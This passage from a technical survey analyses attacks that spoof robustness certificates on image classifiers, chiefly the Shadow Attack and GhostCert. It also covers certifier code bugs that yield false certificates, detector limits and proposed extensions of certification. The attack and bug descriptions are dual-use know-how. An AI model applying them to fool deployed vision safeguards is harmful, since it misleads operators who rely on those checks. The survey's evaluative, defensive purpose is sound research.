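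Most of the results appear only in charts, but the text gives some approximate figures. Against the single network, GhostCert succeeded more often than both versions of the Shadow Attack at all three noise levels, whether the attack was untargeted or targeted at a chosen label. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted success rate was about 100%, while the Shadow Attack's levelled off at 40%. The targeted rates were over 80% for GhostCert and just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. All the targeted attacks succeeded less often against the ensemble at higher noise.

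Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Its spoofed radii were similar to or slightly smaller than the Shadow Attack's. Vo and colleagues call DensePure the most effective defence they tried, though they tested it only at the two lower noise levels and give no targeted results for it. By their figures, the attacker needs a larger budget against DensePure, but the defence does not prevent the attack.

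The appendix gives exact numbers for the ensemble at σ = 0.5, from a separate test on 20 images. With a budget of 2, GhostCert succeeded on 35% of the images in untargeted attacks and on none in targeted attacks, which require one particular wrong label. With the largest budget, 10, the rates were 90% and 30%. The target was the label of the next image in the data set with a different label, so the attack might have to make the classifier label a truck as a bird. An attacker who could choose among several acceptable labels would probably do better.

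GhostCert's average certified radius approached or exceeded that of the source images against the single network, and against the ensemble at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, every attack on the ensemble had a smaller average radius than the source images. The attacked average includes only successful attacks, which may have started from images with unusually small radii, so the two averages are not directly comparable where many attacks failed.

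The Shadow Attack does much worse in these tests than in the original ones, where it succeeded on 98.5% to 100% of images. The original experiments left abstentions out of the success rate and may have started from some mislabelled images, which may explain part of the difference. Vo and colleagues list no penalty weights for the Shadow Attack in their table of settings, so the comparison could depend on how well they tuned it.

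### What counts as a success

In the main text, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image, whether or not it certifies the wrong label. The appendix defines the success rate as the share of images "not certified as" the original label, which would also include every image on which the classifier abstains. An untargeted success rate of 100% therefore does not mean that every attack produced a spoofed certificate, and under the appendix's definition some successful attacks may have produced no label at all.

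This could matter a good deal, because GhostCert often causes abstentions. Vo and colleagues report how often the single network abstained under targeted attack:

| L2 budget of GhostCert | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| Shadow Attack, no budget | 25% | 27% | 34% |

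An image on which the classifier abstains cannot also have a certificate for the target label. The targeted success rate at σ = 0.5 was therefore at most 16% with a budget of 2. With a budget of 10, it was at most 55% at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. These results fit the expectation that a small change leaves the label unchanged, a larger one brings the image close to a boundary, where the vote is split, and a still larger one moves it into the target label's region. A budget of 10 seems to have moved most images into that region at σ = 0.25, but many had not reached it at σ = 1.0.

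Vo and colleagues count abstentions as denial-of-service attacks, since a system is of no use while it refuses to label images. But if the concern is false certificates, an abstention is a success for the defence. The targeted rates are better evidence of spoofing because they only count attacks that obtain a certificate for the chosen label.

### Does the mask matter?

The 20-image test on the ensemble also compared ways of choosing where to change the image. With a budget of 10, the results were:

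| Where the attack may change the image | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| The five most salient regions | 90% | 30% |
| Five regions chosen at random | 45% | 0% |
| Half of all pixels, chosen at random | 90% | 5% |

For untargeted attacks, scattering the change over random pixels worked as well as the elaborate mask. For targeted attacks the mask did better, by six images to one, but this is weak evidence. Changing five random regions worked worst, perhaps because they often miss the object or contain too few pixels. Using seven salient regions instead of five made almost no difference, while using three halved the targeted success rate. The mask's main purpose was to make the changes harder to notice.

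### What the viewers compared

To test this, Vo and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from Shadow Attack in random order, and asked which looked more natural. Each budget had ten pairs, including one with an obviously manipulated image to catch careless answers. They also excluded anyone who finished in under a minute. Nearly 50 valid participants took part for the smallest and largest budgets.

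| L2 budget of GhostCert | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers choosing GhostCert | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

Viewers preferred GhostCert's images at every budget, most clearly at the smallest. But they never had to choose between an attacked image and its original, and they could prefer one image in a pair even if both looked obviously altered. The study therefore can't support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. Viewers in the *SCOOTER* study judged real and attacked images one at a time, which would be a suitable test, but that study did not include GhostCert.

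GhostCert spoofs certificates least often at the low budgets where it looks best. At a budget of 2, it got no targeted certificates in the 20-image test. The study used only successful attacks, so its images at that budget come from the minority that were easy to attack.

### A defence with a declared budget

No other group appears to have published a replication of GhostCert, or a defence tested against it, by early October 2026. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published that month, describes a detector based on the classifier's margin, the gap between its top two scores. If the scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, a perturbation of limited size that pushes an image across a decision boundary cannot also give it a large margin on the other side. The detector therefore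 rejects every image whose margin is small enough to have come from such an attack.

If the limit on the rate of change is valid, the detector catches every label-changing attack within the declared L2 budget, however the attacker made it. But it also rejects clean images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them. Adversarially training the network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

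Those budgets are far below the distances in this section's attacks on ImageNet, where GhostCert used between 2 and 10 and the Shadow Attack about 13. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attackers who exceed the declared budget. An attack that aims for a large certificate pushes the image well past the boundary, where the margin tends to be large, so a detector that rejects images with small margins would tend to accept it. A budget of 4 would in principle cover the smaller of GhostCert's two printed changes, but false alarms are already so common at 0.5 that the detector would probably reject nearly every clean image as well.

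## What can a user infer from a certificate on an incoming image?

Whether the Shadow Attack and GhostCert broke certified classifiers depends on what those classifiers were supposed to do. Neither attack relies on a false certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues called their paper *Breaking certified defenses*, but they write that the attack does not invalidate the certificates, and they place the attack outside the certified radius in the conference abstract. Vo and colleagues report that GhostCert can "bypass" certified defences, and conclude that the limits of certification need to be better understood.

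A defender of certification can reply that shadow attacks don't break the guarantee, because it covers only changes up to a stated size and these attacks make larger ones.

### The case for certifying incoming images

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends the value of certifying robustness to attacks limited by an ℓp norm, such as L2 or L-infinity. It considers a classifier that returns a label only if it can certify the received image at size ε, and otherwise rejects the image. According to Theorem 5.4, any image this classifier labels "is not an adversarial example".

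The proof is the attack-budget argument described earlier, with ε as the budget. But the theorem as written covers every input x, and the limit on the attacker appears only in the surrounding text and the proof. A reader who remembers just the theorem will draw the wrong conclusion about a Shadow Attack image. "Adversarial example" here also means only an image that the classifier labels differently from its original.

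A second result in the same paper does concern correct labels, but only on average. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of photographs correctly with a certificate of size ε. An attacker who can change each photograph by at most ε cannot make any of those labels wrong, so accuracy under attack stays at 95% or more. The theorem assumes that photographs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters what a photograph shows. If the original images resemble the test set and attackers change each one by at most ε, a user can infer how often labels will be right over many images, but not which labels are right.

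Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a classifier where security matters. This is a good reason to want certificates, but a classifier that meets this requirement can still be insecure.

### The case against calling certificates guarantees

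In their 2025 *Position* paper, Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to the way researchers present it. They argue that words such as "certified", "guarantee" and "defence" suggest complete protection, and that an operator who believes this may see no need for other security measures. They fear that certificates will then provide "more security theater than actual security".

One reply is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues agree, but think a false sense of security could do more harm than the improvement does good, because it draws attention away from other protections. Another reply is that certification is still a research subject for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without this background will also make decisions based on certificates, and may overestimate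 them if researchers do not explain the limits clearly.

The paper has no data on whether the harm outweighs the benefit. It cites studies of what users expect from privacy guarantees, but none of people who use certified classifiers. There may be few such people to study, because Mangal and colleagues write that certified defences are not widely adopted, and Cullen and colleagues themselves describe certification projects as far from ready for deployment. The paper's warning is best read as a forecast of what could happen if these systems came into wide use.

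They group their recommendations under six open questions. They want operators to keep certificates confidential and to treat a certificate as one input to a wider risk assessment, alongside rules, other screening software and human judgement. They ask researchers to report computing time, memory and how well the work can be split across machines, so that users can compare methods. The existing competition for verifying neural networks does this for bound propagation but leaves out randomized smoothing. They also want tests on more varied data, and ways to put a radius in context by showing how far apart real images are. They suggest certifying against more kinds of change and for more kinds of model, and developing certification code openly so that outsiders can audit it. Their example is OpenDP, a shared library for privacy software with a process for checking both code and proofs.

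These proposals are sensible, but only the one about context directly addresses spoofed certificates. Even with faster, larger or better-tested certificates, a classifier could still certify a wrong label.

### Networks that reject what they cannot certify

Certifying every incoming image requires a fast method. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the certification check into the network by adding a "reject" output to the usual labels. The check uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a score can change as the image changes. If the constant for label A is 1, moving the image by an L2 distance of 0.5 changes A's score by at most 0.5.

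Let j be the label with the highest score, K the Lipschitz constants and ε the required size. The network computes

reject score = the largest value, over all other labels i, of scoreᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε.

This allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls and a rival score rises, both as fast as possible. If the reject score is the highest, the network gives no label.

Suppose A scores 3.0, B scores 1.8, and both constants are 1. With ε = 0.5, the reject score is 1.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.8, so the network returns A. With ε = 0.7, the reject score is 3.2, so the network rejects the image.

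Leino and colleagues prove that whenever the network returns a label, no change to the image of up to ε alters that label. They also prove a property they call global robustness. If the network is built to certify changes of up to ε/2, any two images within ε of each other get the same label unless at least one is rejected. Regions with different labels are therefore separated by a strip of rejected images at least ε wide.

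"Global" means that this holds for every pair of images, including images unlike any photograph, but not for every size of change. In the example with ε = 0.5, an attacker might find an altered image that scores 1.0 for A and 4.0 for B. The reject score is then 2.0, so the network returns B. Raising B's score from 1.8 to 4.0 takes an L2 change of at least 2.2, so the attacker has to cross the strip, but the theorem does not rule that out.

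No training image has "reject" as its correct label. Leino and colleagues would ideally have the network reject only images that do not resemble real data. Training aims for this, but the guarantee does not require it, so the network can still reject ordinary photographs and accept images that resemble nothing.

The main advantage of Lipschitz-based certification is speed. The Lipschitz constants depend only on the network, so the operator can compute them once in advance, and the check then adds almost no computation to labelling an image. Mangal and colleagues consider such methods ideally suited to run-time use and think smoothing requires too much computation for it. But Lipschitz-based methods restrict the choice of network. For example, standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no Lipschitz bound.

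### A certifier with a proof of its code

Even when the theorem behind a certification method is correct, mistakes in the program that implements it can make a certificate false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. Unlike the Shadow Attack, these flaws produce false certificates.

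- The code could underestimate Lipschitz constants when a layer's weights were small. Tobler and colleagues took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, from the MNIST collection, and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changes what the network does. The code then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and certified at an L2 size of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
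- The code certified any image for which all the scores were equal, at any ε. Such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker with access to the network can search for one using gradients.
- Rounding errors could reduce the Lipschitz constants of a network with extremely small weights to zero. The code would then certify everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The old method of estimating Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below, so it can stop too low. They replaced it with one that approaches the value from above. Their program also calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding.

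The program takes the network's scores for an image, the size ε and the table of Lipschitz bounds, but not the image itself. If it returns "certified", then for every image that produces those scores, no change of up to ε alters the label. The proof of correctness therefore guarantees that an attacked image and a genuine one with the same scores get the same result.

The results also show how often a certifier with a verified program approves a wrong label on images nobody has attacked. Fashion MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

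| Test images | L2 size ε | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong labels among those certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

On handwritten digits, a certified label is nearly always right, but the network's overall accuracy is already 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 57.7%, more than one certified label in five is wrong. The certificate also covers only small changes to the image. The uniform brightening by 0.05 described earlier is about 20 times the certified size in the L2 norm.

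Checking one image takes about 8 milliseconds, after preparation that took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The proof applies to a simple type of network and assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their results. Tobler and colleagues, citing Mangal and colleagues, write that a certified output is not "an ε adversarial example", which rules out only perturbations of size up to ε.

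### A large radius as evidence of an attack

None of these guarantees gives the probability that someone has altered an image. That probability depends on how common attacks are and how often attacked and natural images get certificates of a given size. Ghiasi and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of the certified radius for natural and attacked CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. A rough calculation from these figures, assuming both sets of radii are normally distributed, puts about 29% of natural images and 64% of attacked ones above a radius of 0.6.

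Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which attackers have altered 100. About 64 attacked images and 2,871 natural ones have a radius above 0.6. The probability that an image in this group has been attacked is 64 / 2,935, or about 2.2%. The large certificate has roughly doubled the probability of an attack, which was 1% before the user knew the radius.

Other assumptions about how common attacks are give:

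| Share of images attacked | Probability of attack, radius above 0.6 | Probability of attack, radius of 0.6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 69% | 34% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Real radii cannot be negative and have a ceiling, so they are not normally distributed, and the published averages may include images that the classifier mislabelled from the start. A large radius also doesn't always make an attack more likely. With the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, the same calculation puts 52% of natural images but only 12% of attacked ones above 0.6, so a radius above 0.6 lowers the probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.24%.

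An attacker who has the network can also respond to the threshold by computing certificates privately and submitting only images whose certificates exceed 0.6. All 100 attacked images would then be in the high group, and the probability on CIFAR-10 would rise from 2.2% to 3.4%.

For a user who only wants correct labels, ordinary mistakes may matter more than attacks. If more than about 2.2% of the 2,871 natural images with large radii are mislabeled, the mislabeled images outnumber the 64 attacked ones. Mistakes are probably rarer at large radii than at small ones, but about 22% of all labels returned on CIFAR-10 at this noise level were wrong. The error rate at large radii would have to be about ten times lower than that to fall below 2.2%.

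Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check comes with no guarantee, and that attackers can provoke failures to make a system less useful. The two positions are compatible if "act on" means sending the image to a person or refusing to use its label. However, a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, because the verified certifier did not certify 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. It also can't reveal a successful spoof, which always has a certificate, so it can expose only failed attempts, such as the many GhostCert attacks that ended in abstention.

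### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

A user might hope for a separate detector that flags altered images without changing the classifier. Tramèr (2021) shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such a detector is harder to build than it seems.

He calls a detector robust at distance ε for a photograph if it labels the untouched photograph correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

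1. Run the detector on the received image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search must succeed if the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, because the original is within its range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the received image, and so at most ε from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so the label it gives that image must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

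The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no more training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computation, seems to limit how robust today's classifiers are. If so, a claim of robust detection at ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and other researchers later broke a number of them.

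The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks at ε if it rejects every image that has a differently labeled image within ε/2. Certified classifiers can do this approximately by rejecting images without a certified radius of at least ε/2. This works because certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If the original has a certified radius of 0.5 and the system requires 0.5 for the received image, an attacker must move the image by at least 1.0 to get a different label accepted. This protection covers only originals with a large enough certified radius.

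Published results for certified methods agree closely with the theory:

| Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|
| 39% of images at 4/255 | 37% of images at 8/255 |
| 33% of images at 8/255 | 32% of images at 16/255 |

These are CIFAR-10 results in the L-infinity norm. Each percentage is the share of images guaranteed to get a correct label or, for the detector, either a correct label or a rejection. A limit of 16/255 covers a uniform brightening by 13 steps, so for about a third of the images, no such brightening can get a wrong label accepted. The other two thirds have no guarantee.

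A screen designed only for smooth changes has the same problem. Tramèr's argument from detection to classification holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One could define such a distance from the same ingredients as the Shadow Attack's penalties, so that smooth grey changes count as small. A detector robust to all changes of a given size on that scale would still imply a classifier robust to changes half as large. Building such a detector might be possible, but it would also be an advance in classification. A screen that recognizes only images made by today's Shadow Attack could be much easier to build, but an attacker who knew about it could try to change the attack to avoid it.

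### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Another kind of screen looks for images that do not belong to any class the network has learned, such as random static or a photograph of an unknown object. Ordinary networks can label such images with very high confidence, and an attacker can increase that confidence with small changes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives a guaranteed upper limit on the network's confidence in any label for a given unfamiliar image. The limit again applies to a ball, meaning every image within a small distance of the given one.

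The detector's guarantee protects against someone who disguises an unfamiliar image with a small change. The Shadow Attack starts with a familiar image and makes a large change that preserves its appearance. The guarantee helps against this attack only if the detector already treats the attacked image, or one very close to it, as unfamiliar. There is no general reason to expect that, since an image such as a black swan under a soft shadow still looks like many real photographs of birds.

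In the two-number example, the attacked image was 1.6 from its original, a genuine A, and at least 5 from every genuine B. A detector that accepts any image within 2 of a known image would accept it, and the classifier would then label it B.

To catch this, the detector would have to compare the image with real examples of its assigned label, not with real images in general. For the swan that Ghiasi and colleagues' classifier certified as a hook, the detector would have to recognize that the image does not look like a hook. A detector that could do this reliably for every label would be a better classifier than the one it was protecting.

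## Could certification be extended to cover such changes?

Spoofing works because the attacked image lies outside the region covered by the original image's certificate. A certificate might cover a larger ball, or a region of another shape, such as all brightened or rotated versions of the image, or all images that a person would find similar to it. The main published experiments on such certificates don't use the Shadow Attack or GhostCert, so we have to work out from the definitions whether these certificates would help against those two attacks.

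### How large would the ball have to be?

On two ImageNet photographs, the Shadow Attack moved the image by an L2 distance of about 13, and GhostCert moved it by 4 and 6. A system that accepted a label only if its certified radius was above 13.3, more than either attack used, could not get such a radius from randomized smoothing. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be about 3.5, three and a half times the full range of pixel values. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was already down to 44% accuracy at σ = 1.0.

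Another method might need less noise, but the images also limit how large certified radii can be. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of only 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Since certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, no classifier can certify the correct labels of both the goldfinch and pineapple images at radii above 9.5.

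Smaller objects lower the limit. Suppose a photograph shows a bird that fills 11 by 11 pixels and is 51 brightness steps darker than the sky. Erasing it takes an L2 change of 0.2 × √363, or about 3.8, which is slightly less than the smaller of GhostCert's two changes. These are single examples, so we can't infer from them how many photographs are this close to an image of another class.

A classifier should respond to the pineapple in the goldfinch photograph but ignore random noise and uniform brightening, and no single L2 radius allows both. Random noise with the same L2 norm as the pineapple is imperceptible, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.05, or about 13 steps, has an L2 size of 19.4. The photograph is therefore a counterexample to Cullen and colleagues' claim that the size of a certified ball can be considered a reliable proxy for how detectable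 adversarial examples are.

The L-infinity norm has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16 brightness steps made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet label. Brightening the whole image by 13 steps is nearly as large a change, but it is harmless.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

A classifier with too large a radius makes a different kind of mistake. In an ordinary adversarial example, the label changes although the image still shows the same thing. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the image shows something else but the label stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the two as complementary failures. Tramèr and colleagues define the second kind for a correctly labelled image x and a budget ε. It is an image x* for which

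F(x*) = F(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, and people give x* a different label from x.

People must still recognize x* as one of the classes, so an unrecognizable image does not count. If the certified radius at x is larger than ε, the first condition holds automatically, and an attacker only has to change which class people see.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST because recognizing handwritten digits was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image to alter the original within an L-infinity budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

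| Digits | Largest change to a pixel | Given a new label by people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0% |
| Altered by the program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by the program | 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They then ran a network trained with CROWN-IBP, whose test-set accuracy is proven to stay at 87% or more under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, they matched on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as correct for every image in the ball, including those that now show another digit.

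Part of this failure is due to training for robustness. Among the digits that people relabelled after a change of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. Networks trained against larger changes generally agreed with people less often. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks that were also trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

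A network can score well despite this because the test set contains few images that would expose the problem. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example of a feature such a network might use. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and still does after a change of 0.4 per pixel. A network that relies on such a feature can have both high accuracy and a large certified radius.

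The experiment used nearly black-and-white digits and a perturbation budget close to the largest meaningful one. Every image is within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from a uniform mid-grey, so no classifier can certify two images for different labels at a radius above 0.5. Certified radii for photographs are still far too small for this failure to be common, but anyone who enlarged them enough to cover the Shadow Attack would encounter it.

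### Certificates for named transformations

A ball covers every direction of change alike. We could instead certify only changes we know are harmless, such as a change of brightness. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates based on norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A different kind of certificate can cover them, and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing for this purpose.

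A named transformation has a few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation. The attacker may choose these parameters but nothing else. To certify a classifier against changes of brightness, one makes many copies of the image, brightens or darkens each copy as a whole by a random amount, and takes the majority label. If the random amounts follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, and a share p of the copies receives the winning label, that label is constant for every uniform change b with

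|b| < τ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula applied to one number, the brightness change, instead of 150,000 pixel values. It works because brightening an image by b and then by a random amount is the same as brightening it once by the sum, so the attacker only shifts the bell curve of random amounts. With τ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.51, about half of the full range. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 changes it by an L2 distance of 155, far more than ordinary smoothing could cover.

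Rotation is harder, because a rotated image has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid. This blurs it slightly, so two rotations by 15 degrees do not give quite the same image as one rotation by 30. Li and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. Rotate the image by many angles spread over the range to be certified.
2. Apply ordinary randomized smoothing to each rotated copy and compute its L2 radius.
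3. Calculate how far, in the L2 norm, any rotation in the range can be from the nearest of these copies.
4. Issue the certificate if all the copies get the same label and this distance is smaller than their smallest radius.

The certified balls then cover every angle in between. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet test photographs. The last column gives the share of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and certified for the whole range.

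| Transformation | Range | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared blur radius up to 36 | 51.6% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | squared blur radius up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, ±20% each for the others | 32.8% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% |

An undefended network labelled 74.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 18.4% when an attack set the brightness to the worst value it found. The brightness certificate thus brings a large gain in robustness with only a small loss of accuracy. On smaller images, Li and colleagues also report better results than earlier certifiers, including Mohapatra and colleagues' Semantify-NN. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certify 63.6% of images, against at most 49.4% for Semantify-NN.

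Later methods cover more transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) adds rotational, defocus and zoom blur, as well as pixelation. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 62% for changes in contrast and brightness together. This falls to 20% when translation and blur are added, even though the permitted changes in contrast and brightness are much smaller.

### Why a smooth change falls outside the list

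A brightness certificate does not cover the Shadow Attack, even though the attack mostly lightens and darkens an image. The certificate covers changes set by one number for the whole image, while the one-channel Shadow Attack chooses a number for each pixel, or 50,176 numbers for an ImageNet photograph. Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together take only five numbers.

The ramp described earlier darkens the left edge of the image by 0.05 and brightens the right edge by the same amount. Changing the brightness or contrast of a uniform grey image, blurring it or shifting it leaves it uniform, so no combination of these changes can produce the ramp. For any photograph, the uniform brightness change closest to the ramp is no change, because the ramp darkens as much as it brightens.

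Li and colleagues allow for an attacker who performs a transformation inexactly. One of their certificates covers rotation and a change of brightness, together with any further change with an L2 size of up to 0.05. On an ImageNet photograph, the ramp has an L2 size of about 11, more than 200 times that limit. The attacks in their main results use the worst parameters for a named transformation and do not include free-form changes like the ramp.

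One could add the ramp and other smooth patterns to the list. Suppose we took 16 such patterns, each with an L2 size of 1 and at right angles to the others, and added a random multiple of each to every copy of the image. If the multiples had a standard deviation of 10, a typical pixel would change by only about 0.1. If 90% of the copies got the same label, the certificate would cover any mixture of the 16 patterns with an L2 size of up to 12.8, almost as large as the Shadow Attack's changes. The 12.8 figure follows from the same theorem, but Li and colleagues report no results for such a family, and we don't know how accurate the classifier would be.

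An attacker could respond by using a seventeenth pattern. The defender could add that too, but each addition requires more noise, and a complete set for an ImageNet photograph contains 150,528 patterns. Using all of them would make the method ordinary randomized smoothing again. It would therefore be useful to know how many smooth patterns a classifier can tolerate, and whether an attack confined to the remaining ones would be easier to notice.

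### Does the certificate cover the way back?

Certificates for transformations have a further problem with incoming images. The published results cover the images an attacker could make from a known photograph, but a run-time certificate has to cover the images from which the received one could have been made. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this second region the inverse ball. With an L2 ball the two regions are equivalent, because the distance from x to x₀ is the same as the distance from x₀ to x.

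Applying Gaussian blur to an already blurred image makes it blurrier, so a blur certificate for a received image covers blurrier versions of it but not the sharper original. To cover the original, the system would need a certificate for sharpening. Brightness changes are easier to reverse because the permitted range includes darkening.

Even a certificate that covers the changes needed to turn the received image back into the original shows only that either the original has the same label or the attacker made a change the certificate doesn't cover. A Shadow Attack image could therefore have a wrong label and a valid brightness certificate for it. Covering more kinds of changes leaves fewer ways for this to happen but doesn't eliminate them.

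### Distances meant to match human vision

We could try to measure how different two images look instead of listing harmless changes. A perceptual distance does this with a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists. DreamSim, a leading example, uses 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Its developers tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two variations looked more similar to a reference image.

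DreamSim agrees with people's choices 96% of the time, but it is itself open to attack. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, changed the reference images by an L2 distance of at most 2.0, which reduced the agreement to below 1%. They then trained a replacement whose embedding can change no faster than the image does. For any change δ to the first of two images, they prove that

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

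where d is the LipSim distance. LipSim agreed with people 86% of the time, and 72% under the same attack.

LipSim also has certificates for its choices of which of two images is closer to a third, but these do not cover class labels. In the version with the highest certified score at the smallest attack size, 83% of choices match people's when there is no attack. The share that both match and have a certificate is 66% at an L2 size of 0.14, 45% at 0.28 and 23% at 0.42.

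Another problem is that the theorem proves only that a small change in pixels causes a small change in perceptual distance. To defend against the Shadow Attack, we need a guarantee that a large change in pixels won't change the label if the image still looks the same. The distance d always lies between 0 and 2, so the inequality adds no constraint on d for changes with an L2 size of 2 or more, including the changes of 4 to 13 discussed earlier.

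A classifier could instead take only LipSim's embedding, a list of numbers, as its input. If someone proved that its label was constant for all embeddings within a distance r, the certificate would cover every image whose embedding was that close, however many pixels had changed. A certificate for a Shadow Attack image would then also cover the original image if the attack had barely moved the embedding. There is some reason to hope for this, because Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to give similar embeddings to copies of an image with different brightness, contrast and colour. But the training doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker could search for a smooth change that moves the embedding a long way.

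The proof would show only that images with similar embeddings get the same label. Similar embeddings are only assumed to mean similar appearance, and the 86% agreement on NIGHT was measured on ordinary images. If two images look different but have similar embeddings, a certified classifier must give them the same label, and invariance-based examples become possible again.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that no easy choice of distance avoids this. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a distance would let anyone label new images perfectly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest, so constructing it is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance that is right most of the time could still be useful, but its mistakes would carry over to any certificate based on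 it.

### Guaranteeing average accuracy

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a certified limit on how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when a whole population of images changes. It does not certify single images. The paper measures the change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the images have to move to turn the old population into the new one. Because this distance is an average, an attacker may change some images a lot and others not at all.

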